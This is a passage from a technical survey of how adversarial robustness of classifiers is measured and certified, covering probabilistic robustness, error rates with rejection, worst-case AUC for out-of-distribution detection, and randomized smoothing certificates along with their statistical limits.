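A larger κ now weakens the guarantee. With κ and α both at 0.1, the bound cannot exceed 74 percent even if every example passes, but at 0.01 each it can reach 97 percent. Mu and Lim tested six networks on each of two image sets. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, a network whose training targeted the worst few random perturbations of each image had the highest lower bound, just over 90.6 percent. A network trained against attacks came second at slightly above 80 percent.

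An evaluator who wants only the average doesn't seem to need the hypothesis tests. Drawing one random perturbation for each of 10,000 test images and counting the correct decisions gives a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points when the true value is 90 percent.

The average also hides how failures are spread across inputs and how much misclassified inputs add to the total, both of which a tolerance reveals. A tower robustness of 90 percent could mean that every input fails on a tenth of its perturbations, or that a tenth of the inputs always fail. In the worked example at τ = 0.5, the misclassified negative gets the right decision on a quarter of its perturbations, so tower robustness over the six examples is 86 percent, higher than the clean accuracy of 83 percent.

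A tolerance can also apply to the inputs instead of the perturbations. *Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, uses a verifier to find the radius of the nearest crossing for each correctly classified image. These radii form a robustness distribution. The robustness margin is the radius that all but a chosen share of the images, such as 5 percent, withstand. The metric is still worst-case for each image, and only the choice of image is random.

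Verification is slow, so Kielhöfer and colleagues studied how many images it takes to tell which of two networks has the larger margin. On three networks for handwritten digits, about 200 images were enough, or 100 if they assumed the radii follow a log-normal distribution. The estimate is still rough with 200 images. For a tolerated share of 5 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from the 5th smallest radius to the 17th. The margin also leaves out every image the network gets wrong, so it should be reported with clean accuracy.

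### A ceiling from uncertain labels

No classifier can reach 100 percent accuracy on inputs whose correct label is uncertain. The Bayes error is the error that remains for the best possible classifier. It matters in practice because over a third of CIFAR-10 images received uncertain labels when people relabelled them.

Requiring robustness lowers the ceiling on accuracy further, because near a boundary between classes a classifier cannot both predict the most likely label and keep its decision constant. Zhang and Sun prove that the ceiling on probabilistic robust accuracy lies between the ceilings on worst-case robust accuracy and clean accuracy, and that it never falls as κ grows. In their experiments, most of the increase came at small κ. On the higher-dimensional image sets with κ = 0.1, the ceiling was close to that for clean accuracy and over 27 percent higher than that for worst-case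 robust accuracy.

The reason is that a small tolerance removes almost all of the worst-case requirement. For an optimal classifier under an ℓ∞ limit, Zhang and Sun show that an input that passes at tolerance κ also withstands every perturbation within a smaller radius, which they give as

ε(1 − (2κ)^(1/n)).

With κ = 0.1, this is 0.55ε when the input has two values and about 0.0005ε when it has 3,072. High probabilistic robustness on images therefore guarantees almost no robustness against an attacker, even for the best possible classifier.

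The same theory implies that an optimal classifier gives each input the most common decision among its neighbours. A vote over 100 random perturbations raised probabilistic robust accuracy by 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points for all three training methods on all four datasets.

### A flip implies a small margin

Running a classifier on perturbed copies of an input costs time, and the clean score may already contain the answer. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a simple inequality about this. Let γ be the clean margin, the lead of the largest logit over the runner-up, and let Δ be the vector of changes that a perturbation causes in the logits. To flip the decision, the winning logit must fall and a rival must rise by at least γ in total. Two changes of size a and b add up to at most √2 · √(a² + b²), so a flip requires

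γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖₂.

For a two-class system with a threshold, the margin is |z − t|, and the same inequality holds. A score of 0.93 has a margin of 2.59 at τ = 0.5 but only 0.39 at τ = 0.9.

A perturbation test can help identify wrong decisions only if, among decisions with the same clean output, the wrong ones move more (or less) than the right ones. Kalita and Singh tested this with six mild changes to images, including a two-degree rotation, slight blur and JPEG compression. They scored each measure by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random correct prediction above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among images with similar margins, the size of the logit change had an AUROC of 0.515. For convolutional networks with a retrained last layer, a score combining all six changes reached 0.819 and took 8 to 15 times as much computing as the largest class probability alone, which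 reached 0.876.

The result differs when the clean score itself is corrupted. On noisy images, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. It also distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83 at a radius of 2/255. The largest class probability scored 0.37, worse than chance, because the attack makes the network assign high probability to the wrong class. Neither gain is reliable. The gain on noise almost disappeared when the combined detector's training data contained no noisy images. An attacker who knew about the consistency check lowered detection to 0.09 at 4/255, although only 6 percent of those attacks still changed the prediction, compared with 98 percent before.

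The inequality also gives a screening rule that takes little computation. The evaluator measures √2‖Δ‖₂ on unlabelled calibration images, takes the largest value for each image across the six changes, and sets a cut-off that this value should exceed for at most a share β of images. A new image passes if its clean margin is above the cut-off, and the probability that an image passes and flips is at most β. At β = 0.05, 23 percent of images passed on average, and the share that passed and flipped never exceeded 0.3 percent in 84 runs. The guarantee covers only these six changes, on images like those in the calibration set.

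### Faults and attackers

The argument for random perturbations is strongest where nobody manipulates the input. Zhang and Sun note that safety certification in aviation accepts a small, non-zero probability of failure, and that requiring zero lowers accuracy. They cite an accuracy loss of about 35 percent for training aimed at worst-case proofs, against about 5 percent for training aimed at κ = 0.1. Han and colleagues add that a worst-case test cannot distinguish an input with 1 percent bad neighbours from one with 99 percent. The argument is weakest in its choice of distribution. Uniform noise is convenient, but a claim about faults needs a distribution based on records of real faults.

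Against an attacker who chooses the input, the relevant number is the 6.33 percent that Wang and colleagues measured, not the 99.30 percent. They reply that some attackers are unsophisticated and can only try random noise, but such attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.0003 probability of crossing the threshold, 10,000 independent attempts have a 95 percent probability of succeeding at least once. The claim therefore holds only if the number of attempts is limited.

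A fraud detector faces both adversarial and random perturbations. Fraudsters choose their payments to avoid detection, so the robust true positive rate should be a worst-case figure. Most customers are not trying to trigger false alarms, so the chance that ordinary variation in a legitimate payment triggers one is usually the more useful measure.

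## Scores that cover rejection and many thresholds

Measuring robust accuracy requires a classifier that decides every case and a known threshold. But a bank can send a doubtful payment to a human reviewer, and a developer comparing two detectors may not know what threshold a customer will choose. Researchers have adapted the error rate for classifiers that can reject cases, and the area under the ROC curve for comparisons where the threshold is unknown.

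### Error among the inputs a classifier answers

A classifier with a reject option answers only if its confidence, the largest of its class probabilities, is at least a rejection threshold θ. With two classes and θ = 0.9, it decides "positive" if s(x) ≥ 0.9, decides "negative" if s(x) ≤ 0.1, and otherwise refuses to answer. If an adversary lowers a fraudulent payment's score from 0.95 to 0.3, the payment still goes to a reviewer. To get the payment through, the adversary must lower the score to 0.1 or less.

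Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, define an error rate for such classifiers, the confidence-thresholded robust test error. Write c(x′) for the confidence on x′, d(x′) for the decision and y for the label of the original example x. The error is

The score divides the number of examples where some permitted x′ has both c(x′) ≥ θ and d(x′) ≠ y by the number where some permitted x′ has c(x′) ≥ θ.

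Each test example contributes as follows:

| Answers within the perturbation set | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| At least one confident wrong answer | 1 | 1 |
| Confident answers, all of them correct | 0 | 1 |
| Only refusals | 0 | 0 |

At θ = 0 the classifier never refuses, and the error equals one minus robust accuracy.

Nobody can check every x′, so for each example Stutz and colleagues check only the original input and the worst adversarial example they found. A weak attack makes the numerator of the error too small. The denominator can also be too small, because it leaves out an example if the classifier rejects both inputs but would give a confident correct answer to some third one. The computed error can therefore be too low or too high, whereas for a classifier that cannot reject inputs it can only be too low.

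They set θ on 1,000 held-out clean images, without using adversarial examples, so that the classifier still answers at least 99 percent of the images it classifies correctly. Two networks can therefore be compared at the same rejection rate on correctly classified clean images.

For each test image, they pool the results of all attacks and keep only the adversarial example with the highest confidence. If its confidence is below θ, so is the confidence of all the others. Pooling matters because different attacks succeed on different images. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total against a network trained with their own method. The most successful single run produced an error of 23.6 percent, and the pooled error was 39.1 percent. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, the figures were 52.1 and 56.0 percent.

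### Training a network to be unsure under attack

Ordinary adversarial training shows a network attacked images with their correct labels, so the network learns to be confident on them. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training instead teaches it to become less confident as the perturbation δ grows. The target for an attacked image is a mixture with weight λ on the correct label and weight 1 − λ on equal probabilities for all classes, where

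λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞ / ε)^10 for perturbations up to ε.

With ten classes, a perturbation of size ε/10 gives λ = 0.35, so the target probability of the correct class is 0.41. At the full ε, the target is 0.1 for every class. Half of each training batch is clean images, on which the network should stay confident. Stutz and colleagues expected the low confidence to extend to larger perturbations and other norms, so that the threshold θ would reject those attacks.

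The 2020 comparison covered SVHN, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Both methods trained models on half clean and half attacked images, using only ℓ∞ attacks at the smaller ℓ∞ radius listed for each dataset. The table gives the confidence-thresholded robust test error in percent.

| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
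| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.4 | 100.0 | 11.9 |
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 0.03 | 56.0 | 39.1 |
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 0.06 | 88.4 | 53.1 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.03 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.06 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2 | 98.4 | 52.2 |

The calibrated network did much better than the one given ordinary adversarial training against most attacks that neither had seen in training. Against the attack used in training, it did better only on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 at 0.03, a larger network trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training, had an error of only 43.5 percent. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the calibrated network had an error of 10.1 percent without rejection, compared with 16.6 percent for ordinary adversarial training.

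Almost all of the calibrated network's robustness comes from rejecting inputs. In a separate test on SVHN with one type of attack, its error was 91.0 percent without rejection and 38.5 percent with it. The ordinary adversarially trained network's error barely changed, from 56.9 to 54.9 percent. An operator who always acts on the most probable class would be far better off with the ordinary network.

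### Attacks must aim for a confident wrong answer

The usual attack lowers the probability of the correct class, which can miss confident errors when there are three or more classes and the classifier can reject inputs. Suppose there are ten classes and the rejection threshold θ is 0.6. The attack may find an input where the correct class has a probability of 0.01 and each of the others has 0.11. The top class is now wrong, but the classifier rejects the input because 0.11 is below θ. Another permitted input may give the correct class 0.3 and one wrong class 0.65, which is a confident error. The usual attack still selects the first input because the correct class has a lower probability there.

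Stutz and colleagues maximise the largest probability among the wrong classes. With two classes, this is equivalent to minimising the true class's probability, because the two probabilities sum to 1. Even then, an attack that stops as soon as the wrong class's probability passes 0.5 will miss confident errors that a longer search would find.

The measured error also depends heavily on the details of the search. Their attack keeps a step only if it raises the wrong-class probability, and otherwise retries with a smaller step. Starting from the unperturbed image, it found an error of 5.0 percent on the calibrated SVHN network after 200 steps, 22.8 percent after 1,000 and 23.3 percent after 2,000. From a random starting point, 2,000 steps found only 5.2 percent. An evaluator who stopped at 200 steps would have reported about an eighth of the 39.1 percent that the pooled attacks found. The error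 levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 steps even though other attacks and restarts found many more errors, so a plateau does not show that the search is complete. A stronger attack could also push the error above 39.1 percent.

### How refusals can flatter the error rate

If the classifier refuses every permitted version of an example, that example drops out of both the numerator and the denominator of the error rate. Suppose a classifier answers all of 1,000 test images and an adversary can cause confident errors on 400, for an error rate of 40 percent. The operator then raises the threshold θ until only 100 images can get a confident answer, and the adversary can cause confident errors on 10 of those. The error rate falls to 10 percent, but at most 90 images can now get a correct answer with no risk of a confident error, down from 600.

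Setting θ by the 99 percent rule prevents this, because the classifier must still answer nearly all the clean images it gets right. The rule doesn't limit refusals on images the classifier gets wrong. A network with 50 percent clean accuracy could refuse half of the test set, still satisfy the rule, and make almost no errors on the clean images it answers. Papers should therefore report the share of inputs answered alongside the error rate.

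The rule also counts no error when an adversary uses a small perturbation to make the classifier refuse to classify a legitimate payment. That is reasonable if a refusal does little harm, but someone who can trigger refusals at will could send a bank's reviewers more payments than they can check.

### Ranking positives above negatives

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as τ falls from above the highest score to below the lowest. The area under the curve (usually shortened to AUC, but reported as AUROC by Kalita and Singh) summarizes all these thresholds in one number. With n negatives and no ties, the curve moves right by 1/n each time τ passes a negative's score, at a height equal to the share of positives that score higher. The area is the average of these heights, so it equals the chance that a random positive scores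 higher than a random negative. If there are ties, each tied positive-negative pair counts as one half.

In the worst-case AUC, an adversary raises every negative's score as far as the perturbation set allows. For a random positive x and a random negative z, it is

P(s(x) > max s(z′)),

where z′ ranges over the perturbation set of z.

This metric is common in research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data. The score is the classifier's confidence, the positives are images from the classes the network was trained on, and the negatives are images of anything else. An adversary alters the negatives so that the network accepts them. In fraud detection the adversary usually controls the positives, so the equivalent metric would use each positive's lowest score under perturbation and each negative's unperturbed score.

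In this example, three positives score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The table lists four values for each of three negatives, and the last row gives the share of the nine positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher.

| | Clean score | Highest score an attack finds | True worst-case score | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative A | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Negative B | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
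| Negative C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| **AUC** | 8/9 = 0.89 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 3/9 = 0.33 | 1/9 = 0.11 |

The clean AUC is 0.89 and the worst-case AUC is 0.33. For deep networks, evaluators compute upper and lower bounds on the worst-case AUC, as they do for robust accuracy. The adversarial AUC is an upper bound because it uses the scores an attack finds, which may be lower than the highest scores the perturbation can produce. The guaranteed AUC uses proven upper bounds on those highest scores. Since these may be too high, it is a lower bound on the worst-case AUC.

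### Adversarial and guaranteed AUC in practice

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) computed both bounds for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The negatives below are images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes, and the adversary's ℓ∞ radius is 0.01. All values are in percent.

| Training method | Clean AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
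|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
| ACET | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0 |
| GOOD, 80% | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD, 100% | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

Outlier Exposure trains a network to have low confidence on a large collection of unrelated images, and ACET does the same on attacked versions of them. GOOD, the method of Bitterwolf and colleagues, lowers a proven upper bound on the confidence around these images, using either all of them or only the easiest 80 percent. Outlier Exposure has the highest clean AUC but the lowest adversarial AUC, so clean AUC is a poor guide to worst-case performance.

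A guaranteed AUC of zero means only that the proof method found no useful bound. The worst-case AUC of the ACET network could be anywhere from 0 to 74.5 percent. For GOOD at 100 percent, it must lie between 54.2 and 54.7 percent, but the clean AUC is more than 20 points lower than with Outlier Exposure. The tradeoff depends on the data. The same method had a guaranteed AUC of 97.3 percent against CIFAR-100 images when house numbers were the positives and the radius was 0.03.

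A constant classifier gives every input the same score, so under the half-credit rule its clean, adversarial and guaranteed AUC are all 50 percent. This is higher than the guaranteed 42.3 percent for GOOD's 80 percent version. Bitterwolf and colleagues propose a conservative AUC that gives no credit for ties, so a constant classifier gets zero. The treatment of ties also matters when many scores reach the maximum value.

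Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid most of the loss in clean performance with two networks. A small one estimates the probability q that an input belongs to the known classes, and a large one classifies it. The combined probability of a class is q times the large network's probability plus (1 − q)/K, where K is the number of classes. The large network's probability cannot exceed 1, so the combined confidence is at most

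1/K + q(K − 1)/K.

Only q needs a proven bound. With ten classes and q ≤ 0.2 over the whole perturbation set, the confidence is at most 0.28, whatever the large network outputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier of this kind was 94.99 percent accurate. With house numbers as negatives and a radius of 0.01, its clean AUC was 98.3 percent, its adversarial AUC was 54.1 percent and its guaranteed AUC was 53.3 percent. A stronger attack within that radius could therefore lower the AUC by at most another 0.8 points.

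High adversarial AUCs reported without a proof have sometimes dropped under stronger attacks. The ATOM paper reported near-perfect values at a radius of 8/255 for ACET and for ATOM, which also trains on attacked outliers. Meinke and colleagues retested the published networks with stronger attacks at a radius of 0.01, about a third as large. The adversarial AUC was 14.4 percent for an ATOM network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against CIFAR-100 images, and 0.2 percent for the ACET network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10 images. The ACET network trained on CIFAR-10 did better, at 80.5 percent. Training for low confidence tends to leave the score flat around an image, so a gradient attack has no slope to follow. Confidence-calibrated training works in a similar way, so its 2020 error rates could also rise under stronger attacks.

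### Guarantees that are hard to compare

Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, use randomized smoothing to bound the confidence of any classifier under the ℓ2 norm. Their system, DISTRO, also removes noise from each image before classifying it. On CIFAR-10, they report a guaranteed AUC, averaged over several kinds of negatives, of 88.97 percent under ℓ2 and 59.53 percent under ℓ∞ at a radius of 0.01.

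The ℓ2 figure is not a lower bound on the worst-case AUC at any one radius. The guarantee holds only within a radius that depends on the input and shrinks to zero as the smoothed confidence falls to one half, so negatives with confidence just above one half are protected only against tiny changes. If the confidence is one half or less, there is no guarantee, and Franco and colleagues assign a score of 0. For a negative, that score is the best case for the detector, but a lower bound requires the worst case.

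A guaranteed AUC can never exceed the adversarial AUC for the same norm, radius and data, so readers can check reported results by comparing the two. One comparison lists a network with a guaranteed ℓ∞ AUC of 97.63 percent and an adversarial AUC of 62.79 percent. These values cannot both be valid bounds on the same quantity.

They also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which also covers all thresholds. Precision is the share of accepted images that belong to the known classes, so it depends on how many images of each kind are in the test. An ordinary network's adversarial score on this metric was 82.30 percent, although its adversarial AUC was only 24.52 percent. The test used 10,000 images from the known classes and 1,000 of every other kind. With those numbers, random scores would give about 91 percent, and even a detector that ranked every attacked image above every known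 one would get about 76 percent.

### What an area hides at a low false positive rate

An operator runs a detector at one threshold, but the AUC averages over all thresholds. Suppose 1 percent of legitimate payments score higher than every fraudulent one, and the other 99 percent score lower. The AUC is 0.99, but a bank that tolerates a false positive rate of 0.5 percent must set τ above every fraudulent payment's score and will catch no fraud.

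The AUC can also rank networks in the wrong order for a given threshold. Stutz and colleagues trained several versions of their SVHN network, changing the exponent in the formula for λ. Raising the exponent from 1 to 6 worsened the AUC for telling clean images from successful attacks, from 0.74 to 0.64, but improved the thresholded error, from 43.0 to 32.8 percent. They left the AUC out of their main results because it includes thresholds that reject far too many good images.

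The difference can be extreme under attack. The two-network classifier of Meinke and colleagues had a guaranteed AUC of 53.3 percent against house numbers, but at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images, their attack got every tested house number accepted. An attacked image passes that threshold if it scores higher than the least confident 5 percent of CIFAR-10 images. If every attacked image scored only just above that 5 percent, the AUC would still be 95 percent.

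At the same 95 percent setting, DISTRO did better than the two-network classifier in the tests by Franco and colleagues. Under the attack, DISTRO accepted 34.56 percent of negatives on average, while the two-network classifier accepted 86.49 percent. The proven ℓ∞ bound on this rate was 100 percent for both, so it provides no guarantee for either.

When the adversary controls the positives, as in fraud or malware detection, a more direct measure is the robust true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate α. The evaluator finds the lowest threshold τ_α at which at most a share α of clean negatives score τ_α or more, then computes

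P(min s(x′) ≥ τ_α)

for a random positive x, where x′ ranges over its perturbation set. An attack gives an upper bound on this rate and a certificate gives a lower bound, as with robust accuracy.

In the six-score example, a false positive rate of zero requires a threshold just above 0.70, and two of the three positives pass it. If an adversary can lower the positives' scores to 0.80, 0.65 and 0.30, only one still passes, so the robust true positive rate falls from 2/3 to 1/3. If the adversary can raise the negatives' scores and the bank still wants no false positives, the threshold must exceed 0.97, and no positive passes even without an attack on the positives. An evaluator therefore has to state whether α refers to clean or attacked negatives.

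Li, Akil and Bertino reported attack success rates at fixed false positive rates, which is close to this measure. A detector that catches 90 percent of malware at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and loses a tenth of those detections under attack has a robust true positive rate of 81 percent. Measuring such a low false positive rate takes many negatives, because 0.1 percent of 1,000 negatives is only one false alarm.

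## Proving that a probability stays above a threshold

Robust accuracy and the guaranteed AUC both require proof that no permitted perturbation can push a score past a given value. Most proofs use either bound propagation or randomized smoothing. Bound propagation tracks how far each value in the network can move, layer by layer. Randomized smoothing averages the network's output over random noise added to the input, without using the network's internals, and the proof works because this average can only change slowly as the input changes.

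### Carrying an interval through the network

Bound propagation starts with a range for each input value, computes a range for each value in the next layer, and continues until it has a range for the log-odds. As an example, take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), z = 3h₁ − 4h₂ − 1.

At x = (0.5, 0.5) the log-odds are 2 and the score is 0.88. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, the ranges are:

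| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| h₁ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.2 |
| Log-odds z | 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 − 1 = 0.6 | 3 × 1.2 − 4 × 0 − 1 = 2.6 |
| Score s | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The score therefore stays at or above 0.65, which certifies a positive decision at τ = 0.6. As with an attack, the result of one run can be compared with any τ.

The bound of 0.6 is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.6, and x₁ cannot be both. The true minimum of z is 1.2, at x = (0.6, 0.4), which gives a score of 0.77. The decision is therefore robust at τ = 0.7, but the method fails to prove it. In a deep network, gaps like this between the bound and the true minimum accumulate from layer to layer. Tighter methods track how the values depend on each other, but they take longer to run. *Certified Adversarial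 Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no method of this kind had worked on networks large enough for ImageNet, a set of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Averaging over Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one, the base classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and finds the probability p that the base classifier labels the noisy copy positive. The smoothed classifier labels the input positive if p ≥ τ. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so an operator who wants it must run the base classifier on many noisy copies for each decision.

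Suppose an adversary replaces x with an input x′ at ℓ2 distance r. The lowest possible value of p at x′ follows in four steps:

1. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only the position along the line from x to x′ matters. Let u be that position, measured from x in units of σ. For noisy copies of x, u has mean 0, and for noisy copies of x′ it has mean r/σ. Both have standard deviation 1.
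2. Nothing is known about the base classifier except that it labels a share p of the copies of x positive. The worst such classifier places its positive labels where copies of x are common and copies of x′ are rare. A point is exp(ur/σ − r²/(2σ²)) times as likely under x′ as under x, and this ratio rises with u. The worst classifier therefore labels everything up to some cut-off c positive and everything beyond it negative. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, proves that no other classifier is worse.
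3. The share of copies of x below the cut-off must equal p, so Φ(c) = p and c = Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
4. The share of copies of x′ below the same cut-off is Φ(c − r/σ).

Within distance r, the smoothed probability is therefore at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This is at least τ as long as r does not exceed

σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)),

which is the certified radius at threshold τ. At τ = 1/2 the second term is zero, which leaves σΦ⁻¹(p), the two-class result of Cohen and colleagues. They also show that the bound is tight: the cut-off classifier in step 2 is consistent with everything known about the base classifier, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

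For p = 0.95 and σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645 and the radius depends heavily on the threshold:

| τ | Φ⁻¹(τ) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.282 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | −2.326 | 1.99 |

For negative examples the order of subtraction reverses, so the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − Φ⁻¹(p)). A negative with p = 0.05 has a radius of 0.82 at τ = 0.5 and 1.46 at τ = 0.9. At τ = 0.01 the smoothed classifier labels it positive, which is a false alarm. An evaluator who tests only positives would therefore miss that lowering the threshold shrinks the radius for negatives and can cause false alarms.

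Adding more noise (a larger σ) increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the noisy copies harder to classify, which lowers p. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 with a smoothed classifier whose clean accuracy was 67 percent. At a radius of 3, the best classifier used four times as much noise, had a clean accuracy of 44 percent and certified 12 percent of images. A radius of 1 allows an adversary to change one pixel value by its full range or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

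### What a finite sample can prove

Evaluators have to estimate p by sampling, as they do the crossing probability. They count the positives, k, among n noisy copies and calculate a lower confidence bound on p. They usually use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of p at which k or more positives would occur with probability α. The certificate uses this bound in place of p, so it can be wrong with probability up to α, not counting rounding errors. With α = 0.001 and 10,000 test images, the expected number of false certificates is up to ten.

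If all n copies are positive, the bound is α^(1/n), the solution of pⁿ = α. This is the highest value it can take, even for a classifier that never makes a mistake. With the common choice of n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is 3.81, so no certified radius at τ = 0.5 can exceed about 3.8σ. The cap is 2.5σ at τ = 0.9 and 6.1σ at τ = 0.01. Ten times as many samples raise the cap at τ = 0.5 only to 4.3σ.

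With few samples, a high threshold can be impossible to certify. For n = 100 and α = 0.001, the lower bound on p cannot exceed 0.933, so no input can be certified at τ = 0.95. Negatives have the same problem at low thresholds. If none of the n copies is positive, the upper bound on p is still 1 − α^(1/n), or 0.067 here, so no negative can be certified at τ = 0.05.

### How a useless classifier gets a large average radius

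Papers on randomized smoothing often report the average certified radius, which is the mean radius at τ = 0.5 over a test set, counting misclassified inputs as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the main conferences from 2020 to 2024 and found ten papers that customized a model and claimed a new best result. Seven based this claim on the average certified radius alone.

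Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that ignores its input can make this average as large as anyone likes. Suppose there are K classes and the classifier always outputs the most common one. At least 1/K of the test inputs belong to that class. On each of these, every noisy copy gets the right label, so the radius reaches the sampling cap, and the average over the test set is at least

(σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

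As n grows, α^(1/n) approaches 1 and Φ⁻¹ of it grows without limit. To exceed any target M, it is enough to take n > ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ). (The published proof prints this fraction upside down.)

The average grows slowly with the number of samples. With two classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001, an average of 1 takes about 300 samples, an average of 2 takes about 218,000 and an average of 3 takes about seven billion. But the useless classifier can still score higher than a good one at ordinary sample sizes. Sun and colleagues compare it, on a balanced two-class dataset, with a classifier that correctly classifies 90 percent of the noisy copies of every input. The first three rows below are theirs, and the last follows from the same formulas.

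| Samples n | Always the same class | 90% right on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The ranking changes twice between 50 and 200 samples, though neither classifier has changed. From then on the useless one always wins.

Further gains on inputs that are already easy can raise the average radius substantially. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to an input's radius as raising it from below one half to 0.76. To see whether this had affected research, Sun and colleagues designed a training method that exploits it. It discards the hard training images, shows the network the easiest ones more often, and searches for noise that still causes errors on them. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, it discarded 42 percent of the training images. Compared with plain training on noisy images, the average radius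 rose from 0.534 to 0.844, the highest of the seven methods they compared, while accuracy without an adversary fell from 51.5 to 42.0 percent. The share of images certified at a radius of 2 rose from 6.0 to 20.6 percent, so the method improves robustness for some images at the expense of others.

The recommended practice when n and α are fixed is to report certified accuracy at several radii, using the best σ for each. When n and α vary, the recommendation is to publish the distribution of p over the test set, estimated with a large n such as 100,000. Readers can then work out certified accuracy for any other n and α without running the model. For example, the model above certifies 36.5 percent of images at a radius of 0.5 with 100,000 samples and α = 0.001. With 100 samples and α = 0.01, an image needs a p of at least about 0.81 to be certified at that radius, and 31.6 percent of images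 reach that value.

They count one model as better than another only if, for every value from 0.5 to 1, it has at least as many inputs with p above that value. The distribution of p also gives the certified radius at any threshold τ, but when τ is below 0.5, the comparison should start at τ because inputs with p between τ and 0.5 also count.

### Certifying the average score

In the usual form of smoothing, p is a share of votes. A noisy copy that the base classifier scores at 0.51 counts as much as one it scores at 0.99, so a vote share of 0.95 doesn't mean the score is near 0.95. An operator with a threshold of 0.9 on the score could count the copies with s ≥ 0.9 and require a majority. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) instead averages the scores of the noisy copies and certifies that the average stays above τ. A lower bound on that average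 also limits losses computed from the probability, such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between score and label.

The simplest certificate replaces p in the formula above with the average score. This is valid for any score between 0 and 1, but the bound can be very loose. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, every possible noisy copy scores exactly 0.55. The formula must also hold for a base classifier that scores 1 on 55 percent of the copies and 0 on the rest, so at τ = 0.5 it gives a radius of only 0.13σ. But Gaussian noise can reach any point, so the true radius is infinite because the noisy copies of every other input also score 0.55.

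Their better certificate uses the whole distribution of scores. It relies on the fact that the average of a score between 0 and 1 is the area under the curve that shows, for each level, the share of copies at or above it. Choose levels s₁ < s₂ < … < s_m, and let q_j be the share of copies of x that score at least s_j. The Gaussian bound applies to each share separately. With B(q) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ), the average score at any input within distance r is at least

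s₁B(q₁) + (s₂ − s₁)B(q₂) + … + (s_m − s_(m−1))B(q_m).

Suppose 70 percent of the copies score 0.9 and the other 30 percent score 0.6, for an average of 0.81. At r = σ/2, the formula that uses only the average gives a lower bound of 0.65. The second calculation uses the share of copies that score at least 0.6, which is 1, and the share that score at least 0.9, which is 0.7. A perturbation of this size can't reduce the first share and can reduce the second to no less than 0.51, so the lower bound is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.75. At τ = 0.7, only the second calculation certifies the decision.

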